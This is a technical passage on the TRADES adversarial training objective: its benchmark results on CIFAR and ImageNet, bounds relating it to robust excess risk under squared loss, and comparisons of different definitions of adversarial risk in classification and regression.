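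To study the effect of λ, Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of λ. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the estimated boundary error from 64.8% to 42.3%, while the natural error rose only from 8.7% to 13.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 reduced the boundary error by another 11.3 points but added 5.3 points of natural error, which offset almost half of that reduction. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, accuracy under attack rose from 91.09% to 95.65% over the whole range of 1/λ, and clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the digits are easier to classify.

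### TRADES on later benchmarks

Testing with a single attack can overestimate robustness, as it did in the original TRADES results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Under AutoAttack, the 1/λ = 6 network correctly classifies 53.08% of CIFAR-10 images, about 3.4 points fewer than under the 1,000-step attack. The network of Madry and colleagues correctly classifies 44.04%, so TRADES kept its lead of roughly nine points. *Auto-ART* (2026), which surveys the field and presents a testing tool, cites a later finding that some settings of TRADES cause gradient masking, in which the network's gradients are a poor guide for the attack and the network seems more robust than it is.

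By April 2026 the original TRADES network had fallen to 67th place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but the top network was trained with the same loss, using β = 5. That network, described by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), correctly classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) also uses the TRADES loss. Its largest network leads the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, with an accuracy of 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack.

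The objective has hardly changed since 2019, so it is not the main reason for the 20-point rise on CIFAR-10 over that period. Bartoldson and colleagues used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The leaderboard is a poor guide to the most recent work because its newest model dates from 2024, as Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench*.

Direct comparisons of training losses are more informative. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compared TRADES with another surrogate loss on CIFAR-100, using the same network architecture, and the other loss did better by 1.12 points under attack and 2.54 points on clean images. TRADES remains a common baseline. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) treats it as one of three representative training methods, and *SORA* still uses the 2019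 setting of β = 6.

The loss of clean accuracy has also persisted. Bunzel compared the defended networks on RobustBench with undefended ones. Where the architectures matched exactly, the defended networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. These averages cover many training methods besides TRADES, and the undefended figures come from separately published results rather than retraining under identical conditions.

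### Over-smoothing and unlikely classes

The smoothness term penalises every change in the output within the perturbation set, including correct changes. Suppose the true probability of a label rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance shorter than r. A network that reproduced these probabilities exactly would still be penalised, and a flatter, less accurate network could have a lower TRADES risk.

Pang and colleagues call this an "overcorrection towards smoothness" and consider it an important source of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They demonstrated it in a one-dimensional problem with 60,000 training pairs, where a network trained with ordinary adversarial training did not converge to the true class probabilities. They argue that the same applies to TRADES.

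Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the network should do at x′. In the striped example, the constant classifier has the lowest robust error, so a flat output is optimal under that definition. The objection is stronger if the perturbation has changed the correct answer. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to look at attacked images that had fooled their best network. From the responses, they estimated that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original labels, so a constant output is the wrong goal for those images.

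Pang and colleagues prefer to compare the output at x′ with the correct probabilities at x′. These probabilities are unknown, so they derive a practical substitute that replaces the KL divergence with the squared distance between probability vectors. The evidence that this helps is mixed. RobustBench includes their CIFAR-10 networks and two from the 2021 paper *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that have the same architectures and also used a million synthetic images. Pang and colleagues' smaller network scored 1.3 points higher on clean images and 0.3 higher under attack. Their larger one scored 0.5 points higher on clean images but 0.9 lower under attack. Other details of training may also have differed.

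Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, describe a different problem that arises with many classes. They found that TRADES was unstable and did not converge on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They point out that the tightness result covers only two classes, and that with 1,000 classes the KL divergence depends heavily on classes to which the network assigns very low probability.

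Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.9 and each of the other 999 classes 0.0001. If a perturbation lowers the probability of every other class to 0.000001, the probability of the correct class rises to about 0.999. The KL divergence is about 0.37, in natural logarithms. It would be the same if the probability of the correct class had fallen from 0.9 to 0.5 and the other classes had shared the difference equally. The smoothness term therefore penalises the first change, which is harmless, as much as the second, which is dangerous.

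Wu and colleagues compare features instead of class probabilities. The features are the 128 numbers with which their network summarises an image. Their loss pulls the features of an attacked image towards those that a separate, undefended network computes for the clean original, and away from the features of other images. It also trains the network to label attacked images correctly. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy from 50.81% to 53.29%. It also raised accuracy from 38.09% to 40.22% under a 200-step attack aimed at making the network choose a particular wrong class, picked at random. The baseline was ordinary adversarial training, so the experiment does not measure how much of the gain comes from avoiding the KL divergence.

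## The TRADES decomposition under squared loss

A classifier's robust error is exactly the sum of its natural error and its boundary error, because no input counts towards both. Under squared loss, the worst-case error is generally not the sum of the clean squared error and the squared change in the prediction. If a prediction is too high and the adversary pushes it higher, the worst-case error exceeds that sum. If the adversary can only push the prediction down, the change partly cancels the original error.

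### The cross term

Adding and subtracting f̂(x) separates the error at the original input from the movement of the prediction:

f̂(x′) − f(x) = [f̂(x) − f(x)] + [f̂(x′) − f̂(x)].

Squaring both sides gives

(f̂(x′) − f(x))² = (f̂(x) − f(x))² + (f̂(x′) − f̂(x))² + 2(f̂(x) − f(x))(f̂(x′) − f̂(x)).

The last product is the cross term. It is positive when the prediction moves in the direction of the existing error and negative when the prediction moves the other way. In the car example, where the true average is 25, the clean prediction 26 and the worst prediction 29, the three terms are 1 + 9 + 6 = 16. If the predictions ran only from 24 to 26, the terms at 24 would be 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, so the adversary would gain nothing by moving the input, although the prediction could move by 2.

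This cross term remains because the adversary chooses x′ knowing the sign of the error. The one in the clean risk vanished because the noise averages to zero at every input. When the movement is small compared with the clean error, the cross term makes up most of the increase in squared error. For example, if the clean error is 1 and the adversary can add 0.1 to it, the squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, and the cross term contributes 0.20 of the 0.21 increase.

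For linear functions, the adversary can move the prediction equally far up or down, so it can always avoid a negative cross term. Stefansson and colleagues give the worst-case squared loss at a training point as (|residual| + r‖w‖)². The residual is the prediction minus the outcome, w is the vector of coefficients, and ‖w‖ is its size in a norm that depends on how the adversary measures distance. The cross term is 2|residual|r‖w‖.

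### The bounds of one fifth and two

Peng and Yang write the TRADES risk for a general loss function. With squared loss and equal weights, it is

T(f̂) = E(Y − f̂(X))² + E sup over x′ in A(X) of (f̂(x′) − f̂(X))².

The expected squared error on clean inputs equals σ² plus the clean excess risk, which we can call C. The second term is the local variation, V: how much the estimator's own output changes within the perturbation set. Therefore

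T(f̂) − σ² = C + V.

The noise variance does not depend on the estimator, so subtracting it does not change which estimator has the lowest TRADES risk. The sum C + V leaves out the cross term, so it generally differs from the robust excess risk, R. Peng and Yang prove that the two cannot differ by much:

(C + V)/5 ≤ R ≤ 2(C + V).

For the upper bound, let a be the clean error at some input and b the movement of the prediction. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the worst squared error is at most twice the clean squared error plus twice the largest squared movement. Averaging over inputs and training samples gives R ≤ 2C + 2V.

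The lower bound follows from two inequalities. The adversary can leave the input unchanged, so C ≤ R. The worst error at x is at least half the width of the range of predictions on A(x), and no prediction in that range differs from f̂(x) by more than the full width. The prediction therefore moves by at most twice the worst error, and squaring and averaging gives V ≤ 4R. Adding the inequalities gives C + V ≤ 5R.

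Two estimators of the function f = 0 show that neither constant can be improved. The first alternates between +h and −h on stripes narrower than r. Its absolute error is h everywhere, so the adversary cannot increase the error but can change the prediction by 2h. The second predicts a everywhere except at finitely many points, where it predicts 2a, and every input is within distance r of such a point. These points do not affect the clean excess risk, but the adversary can always reach one.

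| Estimator of f = 0 | C | V | C + V | R | R/(C + V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between +h and −h | h² | 4h² | 5h² | h² | 1/5 |
| Equals a, with thin spikes to 2a | a² | a² | 2a² | 4a² | 2 |

The spikes need not be single points. If they have some width and cover 1% of the inputs, the ratio is still 1.97.

The factor of one fifth arises only when predictions move mainly in the direction opposite to the existing error. When the adversary can always move a prediction equally far in either direction, as with linear functions, the worst squared error is (|a| + |b|)², which is at least a² + b². The robust excess risk then lies between C + V and 2(C + V).

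### Other weights

TRADES is normally used with unequal weights. Let t be a positive number, and divide the local variation by t:

T(f̂) − σ² = C + V/t.

A small t puts more weight on smoothness, and 1/t corresponds to the β of the classification literature. Peng and Yang state their bounds only for t = 1, but their argument extends to any t with one change. The square (√t·a − b/√t)² cannot be negative, so 2ab ≤ ta² + b²/t, and hence

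(a + b)² ≤ (1 + t)a² + (1 + 1/t)b² = (1 + t)(a² + b²/t).

This gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, C ≤ R and V ≤ 4R give C + V/t ≤ (1 + 4/t)R. Together,

(C + V/t)/(1 + 4/t) ≤ R ≤ (1 + t)(C + V/t).

At t = 1 the factors are again 1/5 and 2. For every t, both factors are the best possible, because the alternating estimator attains the lower one and an estimator that equals a except for spikes to (1 + t)a attains the upper one.

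The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is smallest at t = 2, where the factors are 1/3 and 3, and it grows as t moves away from 2 in either direction. The usual β = 6 for image classifiers corresponds to t = 1/6, which would give factors of 1/25 and 7/6 under squared loss. However, β = 6 was chosen for the KL divergence and has no special status for squared errors.

The robust excess risk itself does not depend on t, so one can choose the t that gives the lowest upper bound. Expanding (1 + t)(C + V/t) gives C + V + tC + V/t, which is smallest at t = √(V/C). The result is

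R ≤ (√C + √V)².

The lower bound for general t is a weighted average of C and V/4, so its best value is the larger of the two. If C = 0.04 and V = 1, the robust excess risk is between 0.208 and 2.08 by the bounds for t = 1, and between 0.25 and 1.44 by the optimised bounds.

### Equal rates but different minimisers

For any fixed t, the robust excess risk converges to zero exactly when C + V/t does, and at the same rate. The best rate an estimator can guarantee is therefore also the same for both. This can fail if t tends to zero or infinity as the sample grows, because one of the factors then becomes useless.

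The bounds also limit how much larger the robust excess risk R can be when TRADES minimizes C + V instead. Let g minimize C + V, and let g* minimize R. Then R(g) is at most twice the value of C + V at g, which is at most twice its value at g*, which is at most ten times R(g*). With t = 2 the factor is nine. This guarantee is loose enough that R(g) and R(g*) could still differ substantially at any given sample size.

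For example, the TRADES risk can rank two estimators in the wrong order. With h = 1 and a = 0.8 in the table above, the alternating estimator has C + V = 5 and the spiked one has 1.28, so the spiked estimator appears almost four times better. But its robust excess risk is higher, at 2.56 compared with 1 for the alternating estimator.

The minimisers differ as well. In the earlier striped example, where f alternates between +1 and −1 within the adversary's reach, the zero function has the smallest robust excess risk, 1. The function cf has C = (1 − c)² and V = 4c², so C + V/t is smallest at c = t/(t + 4). No other function does better, by the pairing argument used for the robust excess risk. With t = 1, TRADES selects f/5, whose robust excess risk is 1.44. As t shrinks, the penalty on movement grows and the solution approaches the zero function, which is the most robust estimator in this example.

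With a straight line, a heavier penalty leads away from it. The true line is both the most accurate function and the most robust one, but it has a slope, and TRADES penalises the slope. Let f(x) = x, let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let r = 0.1. The table shows the straight line that minimises C + V/t:

| Weight | Slope chosen | Clean excess risk | Robust excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.0100 |
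| t = 1 | 0.971 | 0.0003 | 0.0125 |
| t = 1/6 | 0.847 | 0.0078 | 0.0279 |

The penalty makes both risks worse, and at t = 1/6 it almost triples the robust risk. Flattening the line slightly reduces how much the predictions move, but it creates clean errors at inputs far from zero, and the adversary can add to them. This interaction appears in the cross term, which TRADES leaves out. A trade-off between the two terms of the objective is therefore not evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

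These calculations assume that f is known. With limited data, some flattening can help because it makes the estimated slope less sensitive to noise. If the adversary can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to r, the local variation of a linear function is r²‖w‖², and TRADES becomes ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients to the squared error. Statisticians used ridge regression to stabilise estimates long before anyone studied adversarial inputs.

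### Losses that obey the triangle inequality

Theorem 3 of Pang and colleagues gives the corresponding bounds for classifiers, which are 1 and 1 + 2β times the ordinary adversarial risk for β ≥ 1. These bounds depend on the triangle inequality, by which the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third.

The proof uses nothing specific to probabilities, so it also covers regression with absolute errors. The distance from f(x) to f̂(x′) is at most the clean error plus the movement, which is at most the clean error plus β times the movement. Conversely, the movement is at most the clean error plus the error at x′, so it is at most twice the worst error. The clean error plus β times the movement is therefore at most (1 + 2β) times the worst error.

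Squared error does not obey the triangle inequality. From 0 to 2 the squared distance is 4, but the two steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Theorem 3 therefore does not apply, and the bounds are wider:

| Weight on movement, β = 1/t | Adversarial risk ÷ TRADES risk, for a distance | Robust excess risk ÷ (C + V/t), for squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/5 to 2 |
| 6 | 1/13 to 1 | 1/25 to 7/6 |

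When the loss is a distance, the TRADES risk is never below the adversarial risk, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the adversarial risk. Under squared error, the adversarial risk can be up to 1 + t times the TRADES risk.

Squared error has the compensating advantage that noise in Y only adds the constant σ² to the clean term. Nobody observes f(X) in regression, just as nobody observes the true probabilities with which Pang and colleagues compare the network. Under absolute loss, the expected value of |Y − f̂(X)| is not a constant plus the expected value of |f̂(X) − f(X)|, so one cannot simply subtract the noise.

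Distances also did worse than their squares in training. Pang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 by ordinary adversarial training with several losses, and tested it with a 10-step attack. At the best of three learning rates for each loss, accuracy under attack was 52.74% with the Euclidean distance between probability vectors, 54.63% with its square, and 53.02% with the KL divergence. They attribute the weak results of distances to their slow growth, which puts no extra emphasis on examples the network has yet to learn.

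They then replaced the KL divergence in TRADES with the squared distance. Over five runs, average clean accuracy rose from 81.47% to 83.50%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.14% to 49.44%. The gain under attack is smaller than the variation between runs. They also varied the weight β, using a larger network and a million synthetic images. Lowering β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28% but had little effect on robustness, at least as measured by accuracy under attack, which stayed between 60.1% and 61.1%.

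### Penalties on movement in regression models

Published tests of TRADES-type penalties in regression are small, and their designs differ from the squared-loss version above. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression*, penalise the movement itself instead of its square. They begin with the increase in squared loss that an attack causes:

(f̂(x′) − y)² − (f̂(x) − y)² = (f̂(x′) − f̂(x))(f̂(x′) + f̂(x) − 2y).

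If no prediction or outcome exceeds B in absolute value, the second factor is at most 4B. (The paper gives 3B, because it has + y in place of − 2y.) The attack therefore adds at most 4B times the movement. This suggests minimising

L(f̂(x), y) + τ sup over x′ in A(x) of |f̂(x′) − f̂(x)|,

where L is an ordinary regression loss and τ a weight. The bound takes in the cross term, which is proportional to the movement, but it replaces the actual error by the largest error possible.

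Mao and colleagues tested this objective with linear functions on two data sets, one from wheat breeding and one on diabetes patients. The adversary could change every input variable by up to 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01, and τ was 1 throughout. They used squared loss and the Huber loss, which grows like the square for small errors but only linearly for large ones. The table gives average squared test errors over five runs at the largest radius, with the worst case taken against the recorded outcome:

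| Training objective | Wheat, clean | Wheat, attacked | Diabetes, clean | Diabetes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.30 | 1.78 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Squared loss plus penalty | 1.22 | 1.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Huber loss plus penalty | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The penalty reduced both clean and adversarial error, so it did not trade accuracy for robustness, though it made no real difference on the wheat data at the smallest radius. On the diabetes data, the clean error of adversarial training fell from 2.53 to 0.83 as the training radius grew from 0.001 to 0.01. These models evidently needed stronger regularisation, and the penalty may have helped mainly by providing it. A comparison with ordinary ridge regression, using a well-chosen regularisation weight, would have been informative.

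Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, applied a similar idea to a simulated drone a few centimetres in size, modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. A small neural network takes six numbers that describe the drone's motion and position, and shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight descent. The network learned from records of a conventional controller. At each pass through the data, the training program searched around every training point for the worst perturbation, then added the steepest slope it found (the change in output divided by the change in input) to the root-mean-square error. This penalises the single worst point, whereas the local variation is an average over inputs.

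Kessler and colleagues then used verification software, which proves limits on a network's output for all inputs in a region instead of searching for attacks. For perturbations of up to 0.001 on rescaled inputs, the software proved that the output of the network trained with the penalty would change by no more than 0.01 at 23.9% of the training points, compared with 17.0% for a network trained without it. When the output was allowed to change by up to 0.1, the figures were 99.7% and 98.5%. In a separate test over a narrow range of starting heights, only the network trained with the penalty provably brought the drone within 2 units of its target path after 20 seconds. The researchers expected the penalty to reduce accuracy somewhat, but they did not compare the networks' regression errors, and they note that a difference in accuracy may explain part of the result.

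Image purification is a larger-scale regression problem in which a network, the purifier, is trained to restore the pixel values of a clean image from an attacked one before it goes to a classifier. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) adapts TRADES to this task with one term for the quality of purified clean images and another that pulls the purified attacked image towards the purified clean one. This did not help, whether the second term compared pixels or the network's internal representation. Training only to restore attacked images also worked better than training on clean and attacked images together. A purifier routinely receives attacked images, and in training the correct clean image is available as a direct target for each one. Training can therefore require both outputs to be correct, which is a stronger requirement than keeping them close to each other.

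## Other measures of adversarial risk and how they differ

When an adversary replaces the input x with x′, the correct answer can be taken to be either f(x), the true value at the original input, or f(x′), the true value at the new one. The robust excess risk compares the prediction at x′ with f(x). Other measures compare it with f(x′), the observed outcome Y, or the estimator's own prediction at x. The measures also differ in what they assume the adversary knows when it chooses x′. As a result, the true regression function can have zero risk under one measure and be suboptimal under another.

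### What the adversary knows

The robust excess risk assumes an adversary that knows f̂ and f but has not seen Y. As Peng and Yang point out, such an adversary maximises the average error over all outcomes that can occur at X:

R(f̂) = E sup over x′ in A(X) of E[(f̂(x′) − Y)² | X] − σ².

In output-aware risk, the adversary sees Y before it chooses x′:

E sup over x′ in A(X) of (f̂(x′) − Y)².

In the earlier example, the cars average 25 miles per gallon, and the predictions run from 24 to 29 within the perturbation set. If half of these cars get 20 and half get 30, σ² is 25. An adversary that cannot see the outcome always chooses the prediction of 29. The squared error is then 81 for the cars that get 20 and 1 for the cars that get 30, which averages 41, or 16 more than σ². An output-aware adversary chooses 29 for the cars that get 20 and 24 for the cars that get 30. The squared errors are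 then 81 and 36, which average 58.5, or 33.5 more than σ².

The midpoint m and half-width h of the range of predictions give the difference exactly. The worst distance from Y is |m(X) − Y| + h(X), just as the worst distance from f(X) is |m(X) − f(X)| + h(X). Write O for output-aware risk minus σ². Squaring and averaging both distances gives

O − R = 2E[h(X)(|m(X) − Y| − |m(X) − f(X)|)].

This difference is never negative, because the average distance to Y is at least the distance to the average of Y. It is also at most 2E[h(X)|ξ|], so seeing the outcome helps the adversary most when the noise is large and the prediction is easy to change.

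Whether an attacker could know Y depends on the task. An attacker who alters a photograph of a panda can see that it shows a panda, but one who tampers with weather observations does not know what the weather will be in two days. Peng and Yang consider it common in practice that neither side knows the outcome. Such an attacker may not know f either, but could estimate it from their own data and use the estimate to attack.

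Researchers still compute output-aware risk most often, because their data contain outcomes but not f. Adversarial training minimises a sample version of it, and the tests on wheat and diabetes data also used it.

### What the prediction should match

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions used in classification by what they compare with the classifier's answer at x′:

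- The corrupted-instance definition uses the true label of the original input x.
- The prediction-change definition uses the classifier's own answer at x.
- The error-region definition uses the true label of x′.

They note that all three extend to other loss functions. Under squared loss, the corrupted-instance definition gives the robust excess risk. The prediction-change definition gives the local variation V, which is the smoothness term in TRADES. The error-region definition gives the moving-target risk,

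M(f̂) = E sup over x′ in A(X) of (f̂(x′) − f(x′))².

Output-aware risk also fits the corrupted-instance definition, since Y is the outcome of the original input. Diochnos and colleagues do not need to distinguish it from the robust excess risk, because in their setting the input determines the label without noise.

The three definitions agree if the classifier classifies every original input correctly and the true label never changes within the perturbation set. Both conditions are plausible for a good image classifier and very small perturbations. In regression, the true value changes within the perturbation set wherever f has a nonzero slope, so the definitions nearly always disagree.

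They can disagree widely in classification too. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" when certain bits of the input are all 1, with every bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the true rule requires 2 bits to be 1, and the classifier has learned a rule that requires those 2 and 18 others. It answers "no" almost every time, so it is wrong on about a quarter of the inputs. By their formula, an adversary must flip 10 bits on average to change the classifier's answer. Making the answer differ from the original input's label takes about 8 flips on average, counting zero where the classifier is already wrong. But reaching an input that the classifier gets wrong takes only about one flip on average. Like a constant estimator, the classifier appears robust under the prediction-change definition because its answer hardly depends on the input.

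For this reason Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, under which an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the perturbed input. A perfect classifier then has no adversarial risk, but one that rarely errs may have a lot. Diochnos and colleagues show that when the input is n random bits, an adversary who can flip about 1.17√n of them (117 when n is 10,000) can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%.

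### A straight line under four measures

A small example shows how the measures differ in regression. Let f(x) = 2x, let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the noise be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that σ² = 1. The adversary can move the input by up to 0.1, even past the ends of the interval, where f(x) = 2x still holds. The table compares the true function, whose clean excess risk is 0, with the zero function, whose clean excess risk is 1.33.

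| Measure | The adversary knows | Prediction compared with | f̂ = f | f̂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust excess risk | f̂ and f | f(X) | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| Output-aware risk, minus σ² | f̂ and Y | Y | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Prediction change | f̂ | f̂(X) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Moving-target risk | f̂ and f | f(x′) | 0 | 1.77 |

When f̂ = f, moving the input by 0.1 changes the prediction by 0.2, which gives a squared change of 0.04. The outcome is already 1 away from the prediction, and an output-aware adversary always moves the prediction farther from it, so the squared error is (1 + 0.2)² = 1.44. The moving-target risk is zero because the prediction is correct at every x′.

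When f̂ = 0, the adversary cannot change the prediction, so seeing the outcome gives it no advantage. The error against f(X) is 2|X|, and its square averages 4/3. The adversary can still raise the moving-target risk by moving the input away from zero, to where the true value is larger in magnitude. The squared error then becomes 4(|X| + 0.1)², which averages 1.77.

Prediction change is the only measure in the table that ranks the zero function above f. Output-aware risk ranks f above the zero function, but not above all other functions. A line with slope 1.65 has an output-aware risk of 0.40 net of σ², lower than f's 0.44, even though f has the lowest possible robust excess risk in this example. Assuming that the adversary sees Y can therefore create a conflict between accuracy and robustness in a linear model that otherwise has none.

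The relative difference between the two measures is largest at small radii. For f̂ = f, the robust excess risk is 4r², and the output-aware risk minus σ² is 4r + 4r². The latter is 11 times as large at r = 0.1 and 101 times as large at r = 0.01. The extra 4r comes from the cross term, because an output-aware adversary can increase every error the noise produces.

### Inequalities between the measures

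A low robust excess risk still implies a low output-aware risk. The distance from f̂(x′) to Y is at most the distance from f̂(x′) to f(X) plus |ξ|. For absolute errors, Peng and Yang conclude that output-aware risk is at most the worst-case distance from f(X), averaged over inputs and training samples, plus E|ξ|. For squared errors they give a similar bound with an unspecified constant factor. The triangle inequality for root-mean-square errors makes it explicit:

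O + σ² ≤ (√R + σ)², and therefore R ≤ O ≤ R + 2σ√R.

The upper bound holds with equality for f̂ = f in the table, where 0.04 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.44. It also implies that O converges to zero whenever R does, though perhaps more slowly. When R falls to a hundredth of its value, the bound may fall only to about a tenth of its value.

The relation between the robust excess risk and the moving-target risk depends on how much the true function itself varies within the perturbation set. Write

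S = E sup over x′ in A(X) of (f(x′) − f(X))².

The prediction's error at x′ can be measured from either true value, and the two errors differ by f(x′) − f(x):

f̂(x′) − f(x′) = [f̂(x′) − f(x)] − [f(x′) − f(x)].

Applying the triangle inequality to each of the three differences gives

|√R − √S| ≤ √M ≤ √R + √S.

Pang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers (Theorem 1). Their "self-consistent robust error", or SCORE, compares the network's class probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x′. For any loss that is a distance, SCORE differs from the ordinary adversarial risk by at most the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the perturbation set. This bound reflects how smooth the data are and does not depend on the network.

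The left side of the inequality implies that lowering the robust excess risk R below S moves the estimator away from f, because an estimator with no moving-target risk must have R equal to exactly S. In the striped example, where f alternates between +1 and −1 within the adversary's reach, S is 4. The zero function lowers R to 1, and its moving-target risk is also 1, the smallest value the inequality allows.

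Pang and colleagues observed the same effect while training a small network on their one-dimensional problem, where the constant was about 0.12. For roughly the first 100 steps, the adversarial risk and SCORE fell together. Once the adversarial risk dropped below 0.12, it kept falling while SCORE rose. They suggest this may help explain why adversarially trained networks often get worse late in training, but they do not consider the explanation conclusive.

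If f is smooth and the radius is small, S is small and the choice between f(x) and f(x′) matters little. With the earlier slope of 6 miles per gallon for every 1,000 pounds, and a weight that may be wrong by up to 100 pounds, √S is 0.6 miles per gallon. The root-mean-square versions of R and M therefore differ by at most 0.6 miles per gallon for any estimator.

When the data are noisy, whether the adversary knows the output can matter more than which true value the prediction is compared with. Suppose the noise in fuel economy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 miles per gallon. Then even f has an output-aware risk about 3.2 above σ², while its robust excess risk is 0.36 and its moving-target risk is zero.

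Prediction change by itself puts no upper limit on any of the other measures, as a constant estimator shows.

### Shifts of the input distribution

An adversary might change the distribution the inputs come from instead of moving each input separately. Researchers usually limit such shifts by a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a given plan for moving the mass, take the average of the p-th power of the distance moved, and then the p-th root. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the smallest value that any plan achieves. Larger values of p give more weight to long moves. In the limit as p goes to infinity, written W∞, only the longest move matters, so W∞ ≤ r means essentially that some plan moves no mass farther than r.

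The perturbation set places the same restriction on individual inputs. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proves that the largest expected loss over all shifts with W∞ ≤ r equals the expected worst-case loss when the adversary moves each input by up to r. For finite p, an adversary with the same limit is at least as strong, because it can move some inputs farther than r if it moves others less. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka) had already given a version of both results.

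These results depend on whether the outcome y stays the same when the adversary moves the input x. Staib and Jegelka's proof replaces each pair (x, y) with (T(x, y), y), where T(x, y) is the most harmful input within reach, so each input keeps its original label. Pydi and Jog shift the inputs separately for each label, which has the same effect. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) treats regression and assigns an infinite cost to any change in y, so the adversary again moves only x. The W∞ adversary therefore produces output-aware risk in all three papers.

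In another kind of shift, the new inputs come with new outcomes. A fuel-economy model might be fitted to cars in one country and used in another where cars are heavier, although cars of equal weight and horsepower have the same average fuel economy in both. Peng and Yang define distribution shift in this way: the distribution of X changes, but the distribution of Y given X does not. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, the expected squared error under a new input distribution Q is

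σ² + E[(f̂(X′) − f(X′))²], with X′ drawn from Q.

For f̂ = f this equals σ², however far the inputs move. In the straight-line example it is 1 for every neighbourhood, while the output-aware risk of the same function is 1.44. The distribution-shift risk, as Peng and Yang define it, is therefore not an upper bound on output-aware risk, although they state that it is for a suitable Wasserstein neighbourhood. The bound holds only if each label stays attached to its input when the input moves, as in the proofs they cite by Staib and Jegelka, Pydi and Jog, and Mehrabi and colleagues.

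The W∞ shift with new outcomes gives the moving-target risk instead. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that, for a nonnegative function φ that satisfies a mild technical condition,

sup over Q with W∞ ≤ r of E φ(X′) = E sup over x′ within r of X of φ(x′).

If φ(x) = (f̂(x) − f(x))², the right side is the moving-target risk. A W∞ shift therefore adds no new measure for regression with constant noise variance. It gives output-aware risk if the shifted inputs keep their old outcomes, and moving-target risk plus σ² if they get new ones.

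Finite orders do give something different. As Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, they allow an attacker to perturb inputs by unequal amounts. For a linear function with coefficients w, and outcomes that travel with the inputs, Mehrabi and colleagues give the worst-case squared error under W₂ ≤ r as

(√(clean risk) + r‖w‖)²,

where the clean risk includes σ². In the example, f has a clean risk of 1 and a slope of 2, so the result is 1.2² = 1.44, the same as its output-aware risk. The two agree because every error before the attack has size 1, and the adversary gains nothing by treating inputs differently. If the noise were normally distributed with the same variance, the output-aware risk would fall to 1.36, while the W₂ risk would still be 1.44. The W₂ adversary moves an input farther when the error there is already large,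 since the same change in the prediction then adds more to the squared error.

Training against this stronger adversary does not necessarily give better protection against ordinary attacks. Staib and Jegelka trained digit classifiers against several adversaries and then attacked each image separately. The classifier trained with ordinary adversarial training and a multi-step attack performed best. They suggest that their W₂ training may not have reached its optimum, or that resistance to the stronger adversary came at the expense of some protection against ordinary attacks.

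### Is the conflict an artefact of definition?

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that the supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from an inexact definition of adversarial risk. They object that the usual definition penalises a classifier for changing its answer even where the true label has changed. High accuracy and robustness seem compatible, since people classify images accurately and are hard to fool with small perturbations.

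Suggala and colleagues' alternative definition relies on a base classifier that supplies the correct label, such as human vision. A perturbation of x to x′ counts as adversarial only if the base classifier gives both the same label, and the classifier under test is right at x but wrong at x′. If the base classifier is Bayes optimal, meaning that it always predicts the more probable label, robustness under this definition does not require giving up accuracy. Suggala and colleagues prove that, in this case, every classifier that minimises the ordinary error plus any nonnegative multiple of their adversarial risk is also Bayes optimal.

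They also show that the usual definition gives the same result when there is a margin, meaning that some Bayes optimal classifier gives the same answer throughout the perturbation set of essentially every input. If no Bayes optimal classifier does this, putting enough weight on adversarial risk makes the best classifier less accurate. They tested this by training linear classifiers on 100,000 examples, with inputs spread evenly over two squares 2 units apart and the more probable label correct 70% of the time. The ordinary error stayed at 30%, the lowest possible, for perturbation radii up to 1. Beyond that, the squares' perturbation sets overlap, and the error could exceed 30% when the weight on adversarial risk was large.

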